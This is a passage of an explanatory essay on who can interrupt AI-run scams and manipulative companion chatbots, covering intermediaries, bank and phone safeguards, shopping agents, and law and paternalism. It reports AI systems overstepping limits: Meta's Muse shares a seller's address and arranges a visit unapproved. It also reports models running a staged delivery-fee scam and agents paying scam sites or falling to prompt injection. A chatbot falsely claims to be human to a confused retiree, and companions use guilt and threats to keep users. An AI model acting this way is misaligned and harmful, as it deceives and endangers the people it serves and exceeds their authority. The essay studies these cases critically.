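Scammers can adapt their conversations too. *One Size Fits All?* cites an experiment that altered scam messages to see how often language models misclassified them. Adnan and colleagues' system caught all 18 of the AI-written scams in its main test, but nobody had refined those conversations by testing them against it. A gang could download the same models, rewrite its scripts until they went undetected, and use AI to produce new versions whenever the detector improved. A published accuracy figure is therefore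 likely to overstate how well a detector will work once scammers know about it.

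## Who else could interrupt an AI-run scam

A gang that rewrites its messages to beat one detector still needs other companies to show its adverts, connect its calls and move its money. Each company sees a different part of the scam, and several could interrupt it before the victim's bank knows about it.

### The help-desk scam, run by AI

Suppose a gang runs the 2024 help-desk scam again, this time with AI. It buys an advert on a social network, and an older woman who taps it gets a pop-up with a number for the "Microsoft Help Desk". She calls, and a voice AI answers. It asks her to share her phone's screen, open her banking app and wire $49,500 to a "safe account", or to buy cryptocurrency if the bank refuses the transfer. While she gets ready to pay, software posing as a "security officer" reassures her on a messaging app.

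| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | What it gains by not checking | Privacy cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform | The advert, its buyer and who tapped it | The advert and the buyer's account | Advertising income | Low for adverts, high for private messages |
| Messaging service | Account details, contact patterns and user reports, but not the text of encrypted chats | The "officer's" account | More users and fewer staff | Low for account patterns, high for message text |
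| Phone network | Numbers, times and volume of calls | Calls to or from a reported number | Call charges and lower costs | Low, unless it analyses what people say |
| Phone software | The call, the screen sharing and the app she opens | The call, or her access to the app for a short time | Fewer annoyed users | Low for settings, higher for call audio |
| Gang's AI provider | Everything the gang types and the model's replies | The gang's account | Usage fees | High, because staff may read innocent users' chats |
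| Victim's bank | The payment, the payee and her past spending | The wire | Lower costs, except where it must refund her | Low, until it asks about her private life |
| Crypto exchange | Her identity, her deposit and the destination wallet | The purchase or withdrawal | Trading fees | Low, since it already has the data |

The companies with the best evidence of a lie often don't handle the payment. The AI provider may have the whole script without knowing who the victim is, and the victim's bank hasn't seen the script. The crypto exchange is the last company that can act, because nobody can reverse the transfer once the coins reach the gang's own wallet. It can check the destination against wallets that other victims have reported, but a gang can create a new wallet for each victim at almost no cost. Delaying a new customer's first large withdrawal would work even if the wallet is new.

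### What banks and platforms can tell each other

If a victim tells her bank which advert led her to the scam, the bank can tell the platform, which can remove the advert and look for others from the same buyer. Meta set up an exchange of this kind with British banks in 2024. The company said early reports from two of the banks helped it remove about 20,000 accounts belonging to a concert-ticket scam network. That figure is Meta's own and doesn't show how many people kept their money as a result.

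Reports of scam adverts help only later targets, because someone has to notice the fraud first, which can take a year in an investment scam. AI also makes it cheaper to replace a removed advert. Removing the advertiser's payment card and linked accounts as well would cost the gang more, because software can't produce those as easily as a new picture and slogan.

### Interrupting the phone call

Phone networks mostly try to stop scammers from displaying someone else's number. American networks attach a digital signature to certify that a caller has the right to use the number shown. British networks block many calls from abroad that display a British number, and banks can list numbers they never call from so that networks block any call displaying one.

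None of this would have helped the woman in the example, who dialled the scammer herself. Her network would have had to block calls to the help-desk number, which it could do only after somebody reported the number. Networks publish counts of blocked calls, but many of those calls would have gone unanswered or fooled no one.

Some banks let customers check a caller through the bank's app. Android Developers Blog (2024) describes how Monzo, a British bank, linked its phone system to its app so that the app shows whether Monzo is on the line. Customers who are offline should not speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until they can check. The app check is a strong defence against scammers posing as bank staff, because a cloned voice can't change what the app shows, but it doesn't help against those posing as Microsoft staff.

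A phone can also analyse the conversation. Google's Scam Detection, available on some of its Pixel phones, checks calls for signs of a scam and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a message. It analyses the audio on the phone and doesn't send it to Google. But users have to switch the feature on, and the people most at risk may never find it. Phone-scam detectors built on language models have tended to miss many scams, according to *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026).

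Android's timed pause avoids having to judge what people say. According to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, a warning appears when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts. According to 9to5Google, the warning fills most of the screen and has a red button that ends both the call and the screen sharing. The user has to wait 30 seconds to continue.

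The three conditions together are a good sign of fraud, since few people have an honest reason to show their bank account to a stranger on the phone. They don't depend on whether the caller is a person or an AI. Google tested the feature in Britain before extending the pilot to the United States. According to Android Authority, Google says that the British pilot helped thousands of people end suspicious calls and avoid losses, and that most British banks use the feature. There seems to be no independent measurement, and a count of people who ended a call doesn't show how many others waited out the 30 seconds and paid.

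The woman in the example would see the warning because she is sharing her phone's screen. In the original case the pop-up was on a computer, and a victim who also banked on the computer would not see the warning. A scammer could also avoid the warning by telling her to save his number as "Microsoft" before she opens the app. The biggest weakness is that he can keep talking during the 30-second pause. Muting the call for that time would give her some time to read the warning without him.

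### How AI companies find scammers

AI companies can close the accounts scammers use, if they can find them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. Its members used ChatGPT to create fake personas and translate chats for WhatsApp and Telegram. They made images of forged passports and trading screens, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts, and shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

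The lead from WhatsApp was probably valuable because many of the gang's requests look harmless. Thousands of honest couples also use ChatGPT to translate affectionate messages. WhatsApp can receive complaints from the people who receive the messages, while OpenAI can see whether someone is using the same ChatGPT account to forge legal notices.

OpenAI judged from the scammers' own messages that the network may have contacted hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars. It does not know the total loss, and it did not report how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban came early enough to save many people. The company has published several such cases. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. These cases show that OpenAI finds some gangs, but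 they don't show what share it finds.

Gangs banned by one AI company can also switch to another company's model. A gang that uses ChatGPT mainly for translation can do this in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing methods and increasingly seemed to use several models.

Models can refuse to help before anyone investigates the account. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested whether they do, using a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture and takes a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations. The instructions never used the word "scam", but they told the seller to get the money in advance and discourage pickup. The buyer paid in advance in 61 per cent of the 1,200 conversations.

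Only Grok 4.7 refused every time. Meta's Muse Spark dropped its role to warn the buyer in almost half its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually kept talking but agreed to payment on delivery. Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi mostly ran the scam as written. In 133 conversations the seller took the money even though its reasoning or messages identified a possible scam. The same model also played the buyer, with instructions on what would convince it, so the 61 per cent does not estimate how many people would pay. The test shows that a gang turned away by one model could easily find another that would run the scam.

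A gang can also download a model and run it on its own computers. It then has no account to close, no company sees its prompts, and it can retrain the model to stop refusing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a small downloadable model suggest that the gang needn't lose much persuasive power by doing this. If the gang rents computers instead, the hosting company could still cut it off, though it may not monitor what its customers generate. Otherwise, only the companies between the gang and its victim can interrupt the scam.

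### Agents that shop for their users

Personal agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots, the company's version, as always-on agents. An agent that buys things is another intermediary between a person's decision and the payment.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay without seeing the user's card details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*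 (2026) describes similar plans for spending caps and restrictions on which shops an agent can use.

Schwab and JPMorgan block AI agents, according to Constantin, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. This is a sensible precaution for a broker or bank, at least until it can tell whether an agent is following the customer's wishes or a scammer's.

### When an agent should stop and ask

An AI agent can do things its user did not realise they had approved, as Meta's personal agent, Muse, did in September 2026. Matt Robb was using Muse to handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising. Robb was out when the buyer came. He later said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had allowed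 Muse to do this, but that he had expected to approve any visit, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Muse was allowed to send messages, and technically the one with Robb's address was no different. Permission should depend on an action's consequences as well as the tool it uses. An agent could answer questions about the keyboard freely but stop before giving out an address or agreeing to a visit.

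Asking for approval of every action would be no safer, because people get used to clicking "approve". *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1 per cent of permission requests in one sample week, and that 13.4 per cent of sessions began with approvals switched off. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The results of an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers are more worrying. People caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a summary by the software company Unless.

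People may review purchases better than coding commands, because a shopping basket is easier to read. Even so, it would be wise to question the user only when the answer matters most, such as before a first payment to a new payee, before an irreversible transfer, or when terms have changed since the user gave the instruction. An automated check could handle the rest. Dots already have one that runs before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

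### Can an agent protect a persuaded user?

A fingerprint check stops an agent from buying something its user doesn't want, but a scam victim will willingly supply the fingerprint. To act as a circuit breaker, the agent would have to question the instruction or delay carrying it out.

A user's own AI agent is well placed to ask about a suspicious payment. Suppose a man tells his agent to send $8,000 to a woman he met online. If he has connected his email, the agent may find that she has cancelled four visits and that her photograph appears under another name. A bank would not have that information. The company behind the agent also has less to lose from a cancelled purchase than a shop does, particularly while OpenAI takes no cut of sales, as Constantin reports.

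But the man can ignore the agent and pay through his bank's app in two minutes. He could also switch to an agent that asks fewer questions, perhaps one the scammer recommends. An agent's refusal therefore works best as a second opinion. Because the man would have set his spending limits before he met her, they would be stronger if raising them took a day or two, as with the delay planned for European banks.

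### When the agent is deceived

Scammers can also target the agent. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rentals and investment platforms, and gave agents running on six different language models ordinary tasks on them. Depending on the model, the agent completed the harmful step on 11 to 35 per cent of the scam sites. When that step was a payment, agents completed it in 28 per cent of cases. They handed over passwords or crypto wallet details less often.

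In one rental task, an agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner even though the site said the deposit would not count towards the rent. Some agents noticed this kind of risk but continued, treating the user's original request as permission to accept any terms the site set.

When Wu and colleagues instead asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models recognised 88 to 100 per cent of the scams and wrongly flagged 0 to 9 per cent of the legitimate sites. So the agents could often spot the fraud but didn't check for it while working on something else. Adding a one-sentence warning to the task made them harder to deceive but also less likely to finish honest purchases. A better design might have a second model, with no purchase to complete, inspect an unfamiliar shop before the agent pays.

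The results are hard to apply directly to Dots or Muse. The researchers used a simple agent of their own, and most of the models were small, cheap ones. They also made sure that every scam site showed a clear sign of fraud before the final step, adding one themselves on about half the sites. Outside the study, many fake shops look normal until the goods fail to arrive, so even a careful reading of the page would not expose them.

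People asked to approve an AI agent's purchase may not notice that the shop is fake. Wu and colleagues found a fake shop, posing as the supermarket chain Aldi, advertised at the top of Google's search results. If an agent chose a television there, an approval screen listing the television, the price and the card would look ordinary. A warning that the shop's web address doesn't belong to Aldi would be more useful.

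Scammers can also hide instructions to the agent in a web page or email, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI offers no guarantee against this and advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, according to The Decoder. Defences that make an agent distrust text from strangers may also lead it to reject good advice. In Squire's experiment, one AI buyer mistook a genuine scam warning for a prompt injection and dismissed it.

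### An assistant that screens messages and calls

Several researchers have proposed AI that works for the potential victim from the start. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* describes a system that answers calls from unknown numbers and talks to the caller to work out whether it is a person or a machine. That distinction will become less useful as honest businesses use AI to make calls. A better screening assistant would ask what the caller wants and check the answer by calling a number it found independently. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes instructions for an agent that reminds users to verify a request before a transfer and suspends high-risk steps.

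Such an assistant would have helped the woman with the pop-up only if she had consulted it before dialling, or if it could see her screen. It would be more useful in a romance scam, where it could compare what a new friend said in March with what he says in June. It could also keep talking to a scammer's AI for as long as necessary, which would remove much of the advantage scammers get from being able to talk at length for little money.

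One objection to an assistant that blocks scams is that people may come to depend on it. Someone whose assistant has blocked a hundred scams may assume that anything it lets through is safe, but a scammer needs only one message to get through. The assistant could reduce this risk by marking messages as "not checked" or "sender confirmed", never as "safe". Some dependence may still be worth accepting for a person with dementia, who can't be expected to judge each message alone.

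Privacy is a wider problem, because the assistant reads what other people write. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that a personal agent's memory may contain information about the user's friends, family and other contacts. A sister who writes to the user about her divorce has not agreed to let a company's software analyse her message. Running the assistant on the user's phone and deleting messages once it has checked them would both help. OpenAI says it plans something similar for business customers, an automated safety review in which it would see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shared more.

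Capture is harder to fix. Whoever controls the assistant decides which messages the user sees, and could favour their own products or let advertisers pay to get through. The user would struggle to notice, as most people did in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. A controlling husband could also set his wife's assistant to hide her friends' messages. Users should be able to see everything the assistant blocks, and a company that sells advertising is a poor choice to run it.

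### Stopping a scam early or at the payment

Platforms, phones and screening assistants can act before the victim believes the story. A warning about a new online friend is easier to accept on the second day, when he is still a stranger, than three months later, when it means giving up a man she loves. The early warning may not even have to convince her, because human scammers tend to drop targets who keep expressing doubts, though a scam run by software that costs a dollar a day may continue longer despite them.

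The drawback of early warnings is that almost everyone who gets one will be talking to an honest stranger. Suppose one flagged chat in 500 is a romance scam that would cost £6,190, the British average, and a warning stops one scam in five. By the break-even test used for payment holds, the warning is worthwhile only if it costs each person warned needlessly less than about £2.50. If the bank instead waits for the first payment, suppose one flagged case in ten is a scam. The break-even cost is then about £69, even if the victim's belief in the scammer has halved the chance of stopping the scam. These figures justify a short message during the chat and a phone call or brief hold at the first payment.

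Third parties should not wait until the payment to intervene if the victim will pay in a way that no company can stop, such as by handing gold to a courier.

Early evidence can also make the later check more accurate. Suppose 100 out of a million payments go to scammers, and a bank flags 80 of those along with 10,000 honest payments. Fewer than 1 per cent of the payments it flags are scams. Suppose a messaging service has separately flagged half the victims and one in 1,000 other people. If the two systems make their mistakes independently, both will flag 40 scams and ten honest payments, so 80 per cent of the payments flagged by both are scams.

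The bank and the service would sometimes make the same mistake, because a man sending money to a genuine new partner abroad may look suspicious to both. The bank would also learn something about his private life that he never told it. The service could limit this by answering only "yes" or "no" when the bank asks about a payment it has already flagged, and by deleting its own flag after a few months. The bank should treat a "yes" as a reason to call him, since he may quickly explain something neither company could see.

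## When the chatbot is the persuader

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he had met on Facebook Messenger and took for a real woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs the story from the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

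Wongbandue had suffered a stroke eight years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He told the chatbot about the stroke and said he was confused. It professed love and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it said yes, then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him and suggested a tracking device for his jacket. He set off for the station after dark because of the invitation, fell near a car park while hurrying to catch his train, and died from the fall three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

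### What anyone could have interrupted

A bank can hold a payment because the payment is a single act, visible to the bank and hard to undo. The bank also didn't persuade the customer to make it. Wongbandue's journey was a single act too, and his death could not be undone, but no company processed the trip. His family saw him leave and Meta had the chat, but neither had both pieces of information.

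His wife guessed that a robber was luring him to the city. The family found the messages the day after his fall, and his daughter recognised Billie as an AI at once. If they had known this on the morning he packed, they would have had a much better argument against the trip, though it might not have changed his mind.

Meta did have one clear chance to step in. In a transcript of only about a thousand words, the chatbot sent the address in a single message, which software could have held. Holding such an invitation by mistake does little harm, because nobody will be there to meet the user. Users who are role-playing would lose a few seconds confirming that they know it is fiction. An even simpler fix would be to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Meta's internal rules, which Horwitz saw, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or inviting users to meet.

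Most harm from companion chatbots would offer no such moment, because it would build up over many conversations, with no particular message to hold. A woman might chat for 20 minutes longer each night and, over a winter, stop returning her friends' calls. A general design choice can lengthen conversations. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, reports that giving the chatbot a relational persona increased exchanges by about 17 to 18 per cent among people who had come to socialise. The increase was similar among people looking for information, who also produced more files, so longer use isn't necessarily harmful.

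### Companions that resist a goodbye

Leaving is the one act in these conversations that software can easily recognise, and some companion apps respond to it by trying to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a company can build a companion without them.

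The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot simply said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and for 42 seconds when it pleaded with them not to leave. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of one more thing kept people chatting. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment didn't help explain either effect.

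An extra minute is a small harm, but these people had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes and had little reason to feel attached to it. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid such goodbyes. Unfortunately, the curiosity hook kept people longest and drew the fewest complaints.

People in longer relationships describe much stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. When one woman suggested breaking up, her companion threatened to kill itself. Another woman got notifications while seeing her boyfriend, asking why she was with him instead. The researchers recruited people online who already had such relationships, so the study shows that these things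 happen but not how often. Some participants valued their companions, including one who thought $40 was a fair price for the help with his mental health.

### Can a company interrupt its own chatbot?

A circuit breaker has to come from someone other than the persuader, so a companion chatbot that suggests the user take a break doesn't qualify. Whether a safety team at the same company qualifies is less clear. Brokers leave the decision to hold a payment to supervisors or compliance staff, and a chatbot company could likewise let its safety staff suspend a persona without asking the managers whose job is to increase use.

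But both groups work for the same chief executive. Two people familiar with meetings at Meta told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about companions and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. The conflict of interest also affects other kinds of protection. Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham quote Meta telling investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue".

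One test of a safeguard's independence is whether the company could weaken or drop it if it reduced use of the chatbot. If so, the safeguard depends on the company's goodwill. If an outside body sets the trigger and the company has to obey, the safeguard is a third-party circuit breaker, even though the company's own software carries it out. Singapore's banks, for example, must restrict an account when the police order them to. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact falls in between because it alerts someone outside OpenAI, but OpenAI decides when to send the alert.

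The chatbot must also be unable to push the interruption out of view or contradict it. Wongbandue's chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under Billie's name, but a blue tick appeared beside her picture, and the chatbot told him it was real.

### Do reminders and time limits work?

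The evidence on break reminders comes mostly from products other than chatbots. TikTok set a default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), which draws on documents from a lawsuit by state attorneys general. Boise State Public Radio (2024) reports that a project manager wrote that the aim was "not to reduce the time spent". The company judged the tool by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. A prompt might work better if the company behind it wanted people to stop.

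The best experiment on reminders that a chatbot isn't human had discouraging results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, made them trust it slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. But they were just as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make up with the other person.

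The experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit from the stronger warnings. It also tested a banner that stayed on screen, which is easier to ignore than a message that stops the conversation. Still, these participants already knew they were talking to a machine, as most companion users do, so the reminder would mainly inform people as confused as Wongbandue was.

Reminders could also hurt some people. Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue in an opinion paper that reminders may deepen the distress of isolated users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises the same concern about people who get support from an AI companion. Neither source shows how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to test reminders before requiring them.

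Limits that lock people out are harder to ignore. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier work in which time limits, lockouts and other obstacles reduced mindless app use but often annoyed people. In the paper's own study, 24 people did writing tasks with six kinds of obstacle, such as a timer that revealed the chatbot's answer for only 15 seconds at a time. All the obstacles made the tasks longer and more tiring, and people found ways to adapt. The researchers rejected long lockouts as too punitive for this work, though they thought such delays might suit products people want to use less.

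Character.AI has limited users under 18 to two hours a day while phasing out their access to open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Imposing such a limit on all adults would be hard to justify. Adults could instead choose their own limit and agree to wait a day before raising it, though they could still switch to another app.

### New York, California and the European Union

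New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. It also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

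The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, either by using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting the person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend this effect, and according to the act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

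None of these laws would reliably have stopped Wongbandue's journey. His chat was probably too short to trigger a three-hour reminder, and it already began with a notice. The European ban fits his case best, since the effects of his stroke could count as a disability. But a regulator would normally learn of such a case only afterwards, so the ban can deter companies but can't interrupt a conversation. The ban's list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness and grief, so a regulator would have to pursue a company that exploited them under the ban on manipulation.

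### China's rules

China's rules contain more actual interruptions. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, has translated the full text, which requires providers to:

- remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use;
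- show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from AI if a user seems to be becoming dependent;
- end the session promptly when a user asks to leave, without using further conversation to hold them back;
- collect necessary details such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact;
- step in and notify that contact if a user is clearly in a life-threatening state or faces a major financial loss.

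The rule on leaving directly addresses the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, and a regulator can test it easily. It doesn't mention notifications sent the next day. Someone could chat for 110 minutes three times a day, a total of five and a half hours, without seeing the two-hour reminder.

The duty to notify an emergency contact goes further than ChatGPT's feature, which covers only suicide. A Chinese provider that learns a user is about to send her savings to a scammer must notify her contact. The duty also seems to apply if the companion itself has talked her into ruinous spending. The company would then have to report its own product to her family, which would give it a strong incentive to overlook the problem.

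An earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly mentioned self-harm. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops this requirement. It also omits the draft's ban on imitating an older user's relatives, described in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. Providers still may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

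Even these rules have no obvious trigger for a confused man setting out to meet someone who doesn't exist. He was neither threatening to harm himself nor losing money. But the chatbot's claim to be real would conflict with the duty to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A large company can easily pay that, but the authorities can also order a service to stop. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off user-created agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before or as the rules took effect, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that users protested about losing their chat histories. The agents included tutors and ordinary assistants as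 well as companions, so some people lost harmless agents they relied on and had no way to appeal.

### Checks from outside the company

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Conversations that the company's software flags | A message or persona, if the company must obey |
| Auditor with access to logs | Patterns across many users | Nothing directly, but a regulator could act on the findings |
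| App store | Complaints, ratings and purchases | New downloads, updates or purchases |
| Card issuer | Amounts and dates | Payments |
| Clinician | The patient, and any chats the patient shares | Nothing without the patient's cooperation |

An independent reviewer is the closest equivalent to the broker's compliance officer. The reviewer could have held the message containing Billie's address, but only if Meta's software had flagged it. If the company also chooses and pays the reviewers, they may learn to let most things through. That would be less of a problem if a regulator appointed the reviewers and paid them from a levy on all providers.

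Auditors are too slow to protect a particular user, but they could trigger a restriction that applies to all users, much like a stock-market halt. A regulator might require a plain goodbye on any app where more than 5 per cent of farewells are manipulative. Auditors could check this with test conversations, without access to logs. With 200 conversations, as in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai's rate of 13.5 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the app would exceed the limit. Auditors would need logs to study slower effects, such as whether a new persona makes the heaviest users withdraw from other people. A company can hide a problem by choosing which logs to share, so the auditor should draw the sample.

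App stores can reach every provider that depends on them, and China requires stores to check an app's safety assessment before listing it. But removing an app cuts off all its users, and a store that takes a commission on purchases gains from heavy spending. A card issuer is more independent but may see only the store's name on the bill. A $40 subscription wouldn't look odd to either of them, but they could respond to a sudden change, such as a jump from $40 a month to $400 in a week, by asking the customer about it or delaying further purchases. This wouldn't help someone whose companion chatbot is free, as Wongbandue's was.

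Clinicians can judge whether a patient is confused, while a chatbot company can only guess from what the patient types. But clinicians are hard to reach in time. Wongbandue's wife had booked a dementia screening for him, but the first appointment was three months away. A doctor who asks about chatbots at a routine visit could still suggest limits on using them, or ask the patient to let a relative look at the chats.

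Users could also have their own check on a chatbot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents a separate AI agent that looks for manipulative patterns in a person's conversations with the chatbot. The agent would be independent of the chatbot's maker if a different company ran it. But the people who most need it may never install it, and the chatbot could urge those who do to switch it off.

### Political and religious persuasion

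The power to interrupt a chatbot becomes dangerous when the subject is politics or religion. If a chatbot spends several months persuading a lonely man to join a church, his sister may call it manipulation while he calls it the best thing that ever happened to him. No later discovery would settle their dispute, whereas a bank can later find out whether a payment went to a criminal.

China's rules combine the two kinds of power. The article that bans psychological manipulation and induced dependence also bans content that contradicts "socialist core values" or carries on illegal religious activities, and the same authorities enforce all of it. Xin (2026) writes in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that the American laws leave the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China builds social values into the design of the AI. A company that fears closure will probably interpret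 the political bans broadly, however it treats the bans on manipulation.

Outside reviewers of political chatbots should judge the chatbots' methods and ignore their opinions. They could forbid a chatbot to pose as a human voter, hide who is paying for its arguments or make it hard for someone to leave the conversation. Reviewers could test their own fairness by asking whether they would step in if the chatbot used the same methods to argue for the opposite side.

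Disclosure may be better than interruption here. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared an unlabelled chatbot with one labelled as AI and one whose label said it had instructions to change the user's opinion. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion, without anyone having to judge the arguments or stop the conversation. A dishonest company could omit the label, but an auditor could check the chatbot's instructions for a hidden political goal without reading any user's chats.

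This approach would allow a lot of persuasion. A chatbot that admits its purpose and argues honestly may still change many votes, and a third party should not stop it for that reason. Danger to someone's life can justify intervention, even when the belief behind it is religious. If a man comes to believe through his chats that he is a prophet, the company shouldn't alert his family. But if he says he will stop taking his insulin because God has cured him, the company should respond as it would to someone giving up insulin for a fad diet.

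## When interrupting an adult's choice is justified

Most people would thank a bank for stopping them from wiring their savings to a criminal. But the customer is usually a competent adult spending their own money, and the bank may be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it roughly as restricting someone's liberty solely for that person's own good.

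Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice only to check or ensure that it is voluntary. Hard paternalism means overriding even a voluntary choice for the person's own good. A bank practices soft paternalism when it holds a customer's wire for two days while it checks her story. It would be practicing hard paternalism if it knew she understood the risk and still refused to send the money.

The case for pauses relies on soft paternalism and has four premises:

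1. A choice produced by deception or manipulation is not fully the person's own.
2. A short pause to check for this does not override the person's will.
3. Intermediaries can recognise such cases well enough.
4. The burdens are small and fairly shared.

If all four are true, such pauses are permissible. The argument doesn't show that firms must impose them, or that anyone may block a choice permanently.

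### From the unsafe bridge to the bank counter

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may restrict an adult only to prevent harm to others. But Mill also says that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

A scam victim is in a similar position, since she wants to protect her savings and is about to lose them. But when harm is only possible, Mill thinks others should warn the man and then let him cross the bridge. A bank usually has time to warn the customer, so on this reasoning alone it should do that and then send the money.

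Mill makes an exception for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly. The frightened help-desk victim fits the last group well. A man four months into a romance scam might fit too, but a definition of "absorbed" that includes him could also include anyone newly in love.

Mill's discussion of selling poisons is closer to a bank teller's work. He suggests that sellers could record the buyer's name, ask what the poison is for and sometimes require a third person to be present. He opposes demanding a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive or impossible to buy for legitimate uses. Mill wanted to deter murderers, not to protect buyers from themselves, but his concern about burdening legitimate buyers also applies to bank customers. Requiring a relative's consent for every large payment would burden them heavily, while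 asking about an unusual payment burdens them only a little.

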